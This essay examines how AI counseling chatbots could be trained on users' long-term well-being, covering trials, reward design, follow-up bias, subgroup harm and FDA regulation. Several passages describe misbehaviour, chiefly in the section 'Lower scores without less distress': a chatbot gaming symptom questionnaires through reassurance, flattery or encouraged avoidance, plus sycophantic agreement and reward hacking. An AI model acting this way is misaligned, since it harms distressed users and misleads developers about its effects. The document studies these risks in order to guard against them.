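Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues tested the alert and the change of approach together in *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures* (2019). They gave 251 Swedish patients with insomnia nine weeks of online cognitive behavioral therapy, with weekly written messages from a therapist. In the fourth week, an algorithm classified 102 patients as likely to fail. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to continue as before. Therapists telephoned the other half for about 30 minutes to find out what was getting in the way, then adapted the treatment, usually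 with telephone support, printed materials or more reminders. The therapists could not add new topics, such as worry or relationship problems.

About 47% of the patients with adapted treatment at least halved their insomnia score, compared with about 26% of those who continued as before. Their odds of treatment failure were a third as high. This is a large benefit for a simple change, but patients with adapted treatment also got more therapist time (180 minutes in total, compared with 111 for patients in standard treatment). It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from a better plan and how much from more attention.

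The extra time would also be hard to provide on a large scale. If a service with a million users flagged the same share of them and gave each flagged user an extra 69 minutes, it would need about 465,000 hours of therapists' time. Software would have to make most of the changes, and this trial did not test that.

*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* describes a chronic pain trial in which a reinforcement learning system adjusted the type and intensity of patients' support. It used their daily pedometer step counts as a sign of how well they were functioning. According to Psychiatric News' *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2022), these patients' outcomes were no worse than those of patients who had standard telephone therapy, even though therapists spent less time on them. The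 system had new outcome data to learn from every day, but it decided only how much help each patient got and in what form, which is a much simpler choice than what to say to someone in distress.

Kirk and colleagues compared five settings of one model in a four-week trial, which 89% of participants completed. The trial is a precedent for the randomized comparison of versions. The researchers did not use the health scores they collected to train a better model, but a developer could have.

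### Turning a later outcome into a reward

Training needs a score for what the chatbot wrote, and a questionnaire four weeks later doesn't directly provide one. Anderson, Kumar, Tay and Vold discuss this problem in *Position*. They want developers to offer at least one optional mode that prioritizes users' long-term well-being over replies they like immediately. Their example is a user who keeps asking whether a slow reply from someone they are dating is a bad sign. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time, but repeating it for several weeks can keep the user from facing what is happening, even though no single reply would look like a mistake.

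The easiest solution is to score each reply for features that psychology links to well-being. Anderson and colleagues suggest checking whether a reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to consider another person's point of view, and keeps sympathy separate from endorsement. A grader can judge these immediately, without following up with the user. Proving that the features matter is harder, because psychologists and computer scientists must compare them with real outcomes. Most developers have skipped this work. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for the reward models used in long counseling dialogues, notes that little research has systematically tested whether such models capture long-term therapeutic goals.

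A more expensive method is to train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from a conversation that is still going on. Each reply then earns the change in the prediction:

reward = prediction after the reply − prediction before the reply

When the real outcome is known, the final reward is that outcome minus the last prediction. Suppose the model first predicts that Maria will improve by 10 points. One reply raises the prediction to 12, the next lowers it to 11, and at follow-up she has improved by 15. The rewards are +2, −1 and +4, which add up to 5, her actual improvement minus the first prediction. The predictions in between don't affect this total, so the chatbot can't gain overall from remarks that only make Maria's prospects look better for a while.

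This technique, called potential-based shaping, gives the chatbot frequent feedback without changing which behavior is best in the long run. Anderson and colleagues point out that it doesn't help a developer choose the right outcome. It also works only if the developer learns the real outcome. If most users never answer the follow-up and the developer treats the last prediction as the result, the chatbot will earn rewards simply for raising the prediction.

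The slowest method is to compare whole conversations, or series of them, and train the model to produce more like those followed by better outcomes. One user might later report more clarity about a relationship, while another says, "I wish I'd seen it sooner." The developer doesn't have to decide which reply made the difference, but has to wait weeks for each label. Many labels will also be misleading. For example, the first user's clarity may have come from meeting someone better, not from the conversations.

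The methods work best in combination. A developer could collect outcomes from several thousand users, find which features of a reply predict improvement, and use those features for everyday training. The randomized comparison would then show whether users of the resulting model did better. Anderson and colleagues would also keep helpfulness, support, truthfulness and the user's independence as separate targets, with explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

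### Objections to training for well-being

Anderson and colleagues answer four objections, one of which is that training on preferences is the right default because most people want a pleasant assistant and would find one that looked after their well-being intrusive. They reply that the default can stay, since users would have to choose the new mode. This protects people from unwanted advice, but it may miss those who most need a second opinion, because people who enjoy agreement are unlikely to sign up for a mode meant to challenge them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots, more than half preferred the sycophantic one.

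Critics also say that long-term outcomes are too noisy to measure and too private to collect. Anderson and colleagues concede much of this, but reply that companies already train on engagement and similar measures, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. They ask for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. For some of the steps, a service could collect very little. To compare two versions, it needs only the version each user had and that user's scores. Clinicians who review failed cases have to read intimate conversations, so the service should ask for separate permission. Therabot's staff monitored all messages in near real time during the trial, but the team never used them to train the model, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

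The charge of paternalism is harder to answer, because someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome. A user who leaves a secure job to paint may have worse anxiety scores for a year and still not regret the choice. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the chatbot disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to check those too. It would also help to count progress toward goals that users set themselves, as Hull and colleagues did.

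The remaining objection is that developers can solve the problem with better product design, without changing training. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval will keep undermining such features. The simulation by Williams and colleagues partly supports them, since filters did not reliably stop a chatbot from learning what pleased its users. But in the Swedish insomnia trial, an alert and a telephone call helped patients without any retraining. A developer who isn't ready to train on outcomes could still introduce the first half of the loop.

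### Users who vanish before the follow-up

Missing follow-up answers can make a bad version of an AI counselor look good. Suppose that 10,000 people use each of two versions, and that 600 get worse with either one. With the old version, 40% of users answer the follow-up, whether or not they got worse, so the measured deterioration rate is 240 out of 4,000, or 6%. The new version annoys people who are struggling, so only 20% of those who get worse answer, while everyone else still answers at 40%. The measured rate falls to 120 out of 3,880, or 3.1%, even though just as many people got worse.

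To guard against this, staff could call a random sample of the users who did not answer. In the example, 480 of the new version's 6,120 silent users got worse, so 500 calls would reach about 39 of them if everyone picked up. The service could then estimate that the true rate was close to 6%. It should also count every user in the group they were assigned to, including those who stopped after one conversation.

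Telephone follow-up has worked on a small scale. Forsell and colleagues called patients who had not filled in the final questionnaire, and in the end lacked a score for only 1.2%. But those patients had visited a clinic for an assessment and had a therapist who wrote to them. Someone who tried a chatbot once has less reason to take the call. At the meeting that the FDA summarized, the clinical researcher Patricia Areán said that people take part more in trials with some human contact, and that payments help but carry risks in remote trials.

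### Recovery that would have come anyway

A chatbot's users, like a counselor's clients, may recover without help. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Among the 173 who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points with the chatbot and by 7.26 in a control group, so the control group improved about three-quarters as much. If a chatbot learned from before-and-after scores alone, the full 9.84 points would be counted as an effect of the session.

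Random assignment deals with this problem, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than any other safeguard in the loop. If users of both versions would improve equally with time alone, the difference between the versions is unaffected. But the comparison shows only which version is better, and both could be worse than no chatbot. The service should therefore also occasionally compare its chatbot with an alternative such as a self-help course. The FDA's advisers likewise wanted trials to use stronger comparisons than a waiting list.

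### Which reply made the difference

Over six weeks, a user may read hundreds of replies and then fill in one questionnaire. Suppose that the chatbot's behavior explains 5% of the variation in outcomes, about as much as differences between therapists do, and that this is spread evenly over 200 separate choices, such as whether to question an excuse. Each choice then explains 0.025%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one such choice, the developer needs about

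n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.00025

or 31,000 users. A human counselor could never learn this from experience, but a large service could if it varied that choice at random and kept everything else the same. Without random variation, the developer would face the same bias as a counselor who chooses each approach to suit the client.

Researchers have used similar methods for behavior that is easier to measure. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* compared a learning version of the assistant with a random version, a fixed version and a control group, in a trial with 7,711 people. From the month before the trial to its first month, daily steps rose by 676 with the learning version, 467 with the random one and 390 in the control group. In the second month, the learning version's lead over the random one shrank from 209 steps to 137. Learning helped, but a developer who looked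 only at the first month would have overestimated how much. Counseling would be harder, because recovery can't be counted every day the way phones count steps.

### Lower scores without less distress

A chatbot trained to reduce questionnaire scores might learn to do so without helping anyone, even if its developer never intended this. It could tell users shortly before the questionnaire that everyone feels tired and hopeless sometimes, so that they rate the same symptoms as milder. It could praise their progress so warmly that they would feel ungrateful reporting none. Or it could help them avoid whatever upsets them, which might lower their scores for several weeks while the problem got worse.

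Researchers who train counseling models on simpler rewards have run into this problem. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) warns that a model can score well by following a reward's rules while writing "clinically meaningless content". The researchers combined several rewards, including for fluent text, correct recognition of emotions and relevance to the patient's problem. This makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but they all score the text, so a model could satisfy every reward and leave the patient just as depressed.

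A better safeguard is to keep some measures out of training. The service would give the questionnaire on a separate page, where the chatbot could not comment on it, and would train the chatbot on only some of the results. It would judge new versions partly by measures the chatbot had never learned from, such as days missed from work or interviews by clinicians who don't know which version a user had. If, for example, a new version lowers PHQ-9 scores by two points more than the old one but the interviewers find no difference, the developer should suspect that the chatbot has learned to influence the answers, and should read conversations from the days before the questionnaire.

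Such a gap does not prove that the scores are distorted, because the interviews may be less sensitive to change. The studies of progress feedback that used a separate questionnaire have the same ambiguity. It is still unclear how badly a chatbot trained on symptom scores would distort them and whether separate measures would reveal the distortion.

### Harm to a small group

Even accurate scores from every user can hide serious harm if the developer looks only at the average. In an invented example, 98% of users deteriorate at a rate of 5% with the old version and 4.5% with the new one. In the other 2%, perhaps people who depend heavily on the chatbot, the rate rises from 10% to 30%. The numbers for 100,000 users are as follows:

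| Users | Number | Worse with the old version | Worse with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 98,000 | 4,900 (5%) | 4,410 (4.5%) |
| Small group | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 600 (30%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 5,100 (5.10%) | 5,010 (5.01%) |

The overall rate falls slightly, so the new version would probably pass a release test that measured only the average, even though it tripled the harm in the small group. Training on approval produced a similar split between users in simulations by Williams and colleagues.

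The harm is easy to detect if the developer analyzes the groups separately. A release test with 23,500 users per version would include about 470 people from the small group in each version. About 47 of them would get worse with the old version and 141 with the new one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Even with only 60 people from that group per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. The developer would need about 930,000 users per version to detect the tiny improvement in the overall rate.

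Knowing which groups to check is harder. User records don't show who is susceptible, so the developer has to use signs such as age, severity at the start, earlier crises or hours spent with the chatbot each day. An imperfect sign can be enough. If the heaviest-using 10% of users include everyone in the vulnerable 2%, the deterioration rate among heavy users rises from 6% to 9.6%, and about 870 of them per version would be enough to detect the rise. But checking more groups produces more false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, 50 separate tests at the usual 5% level will produce two or three on average. The developer should confirm any alarm with new users, and keep the doubtful version away from that group in the meantime.

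Once the developer can identify the small group that does worse with the new version, it can keep that group on the old version and give everyone else the new one. It then doesn't need to release the new version to everyone, which some people might defend because it would spare 490 people and harm 400.

Anderson and colleagues also recommend comparing groups, especially in who receives agreement, pushback or a refusal. They want providers to repeat the same tests after every major update and publish whether the model has become more affirming. These tests would be quicker than waiting for outcomes, but would miss harm that doesn't come from agreement. Existing trials of counseling chatbots are too small to test monitoring by subgroup. In the Therabot trial, for example, 106 people used the chatbot, so a subgroup of 2% would be two people.

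### What regulators require

In the United States, software intended to treat a mental disorder can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review before sale. Manufacturers can already get a plan for future updates approved in advance. By November 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. Its advisers recommended that makers of such devices watch for declining performance and overuse, give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm, and measure how well people function as well as their PHQ-9 scores. MedTech Dive later reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it describes as neither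 guidance nor a proposal to change policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the paper suggests repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of samples, and monitoring for worse performance. In the paper, the agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

These ideas would cover much of the outcome loop, but they are not yet requirements. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), expects that formal policy could take months or years. It also says the agency is asking how manufacturers can detect updates to other companies' models, since these could change a chatbot even if its maker hasn't altered it. Several US states, including Illinois, are also looking at AI in mental health, as Covington noted in *FDA to Convene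 Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025). An industry speaker at the FDA's meeting said that shared testing facilities and supervised trial settings for new products are beginning to appear in the European Union. The meeting expressly excluded widely available AI tools, although most people use these. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 68% of the British adults who had used AI for company or emotional support had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.
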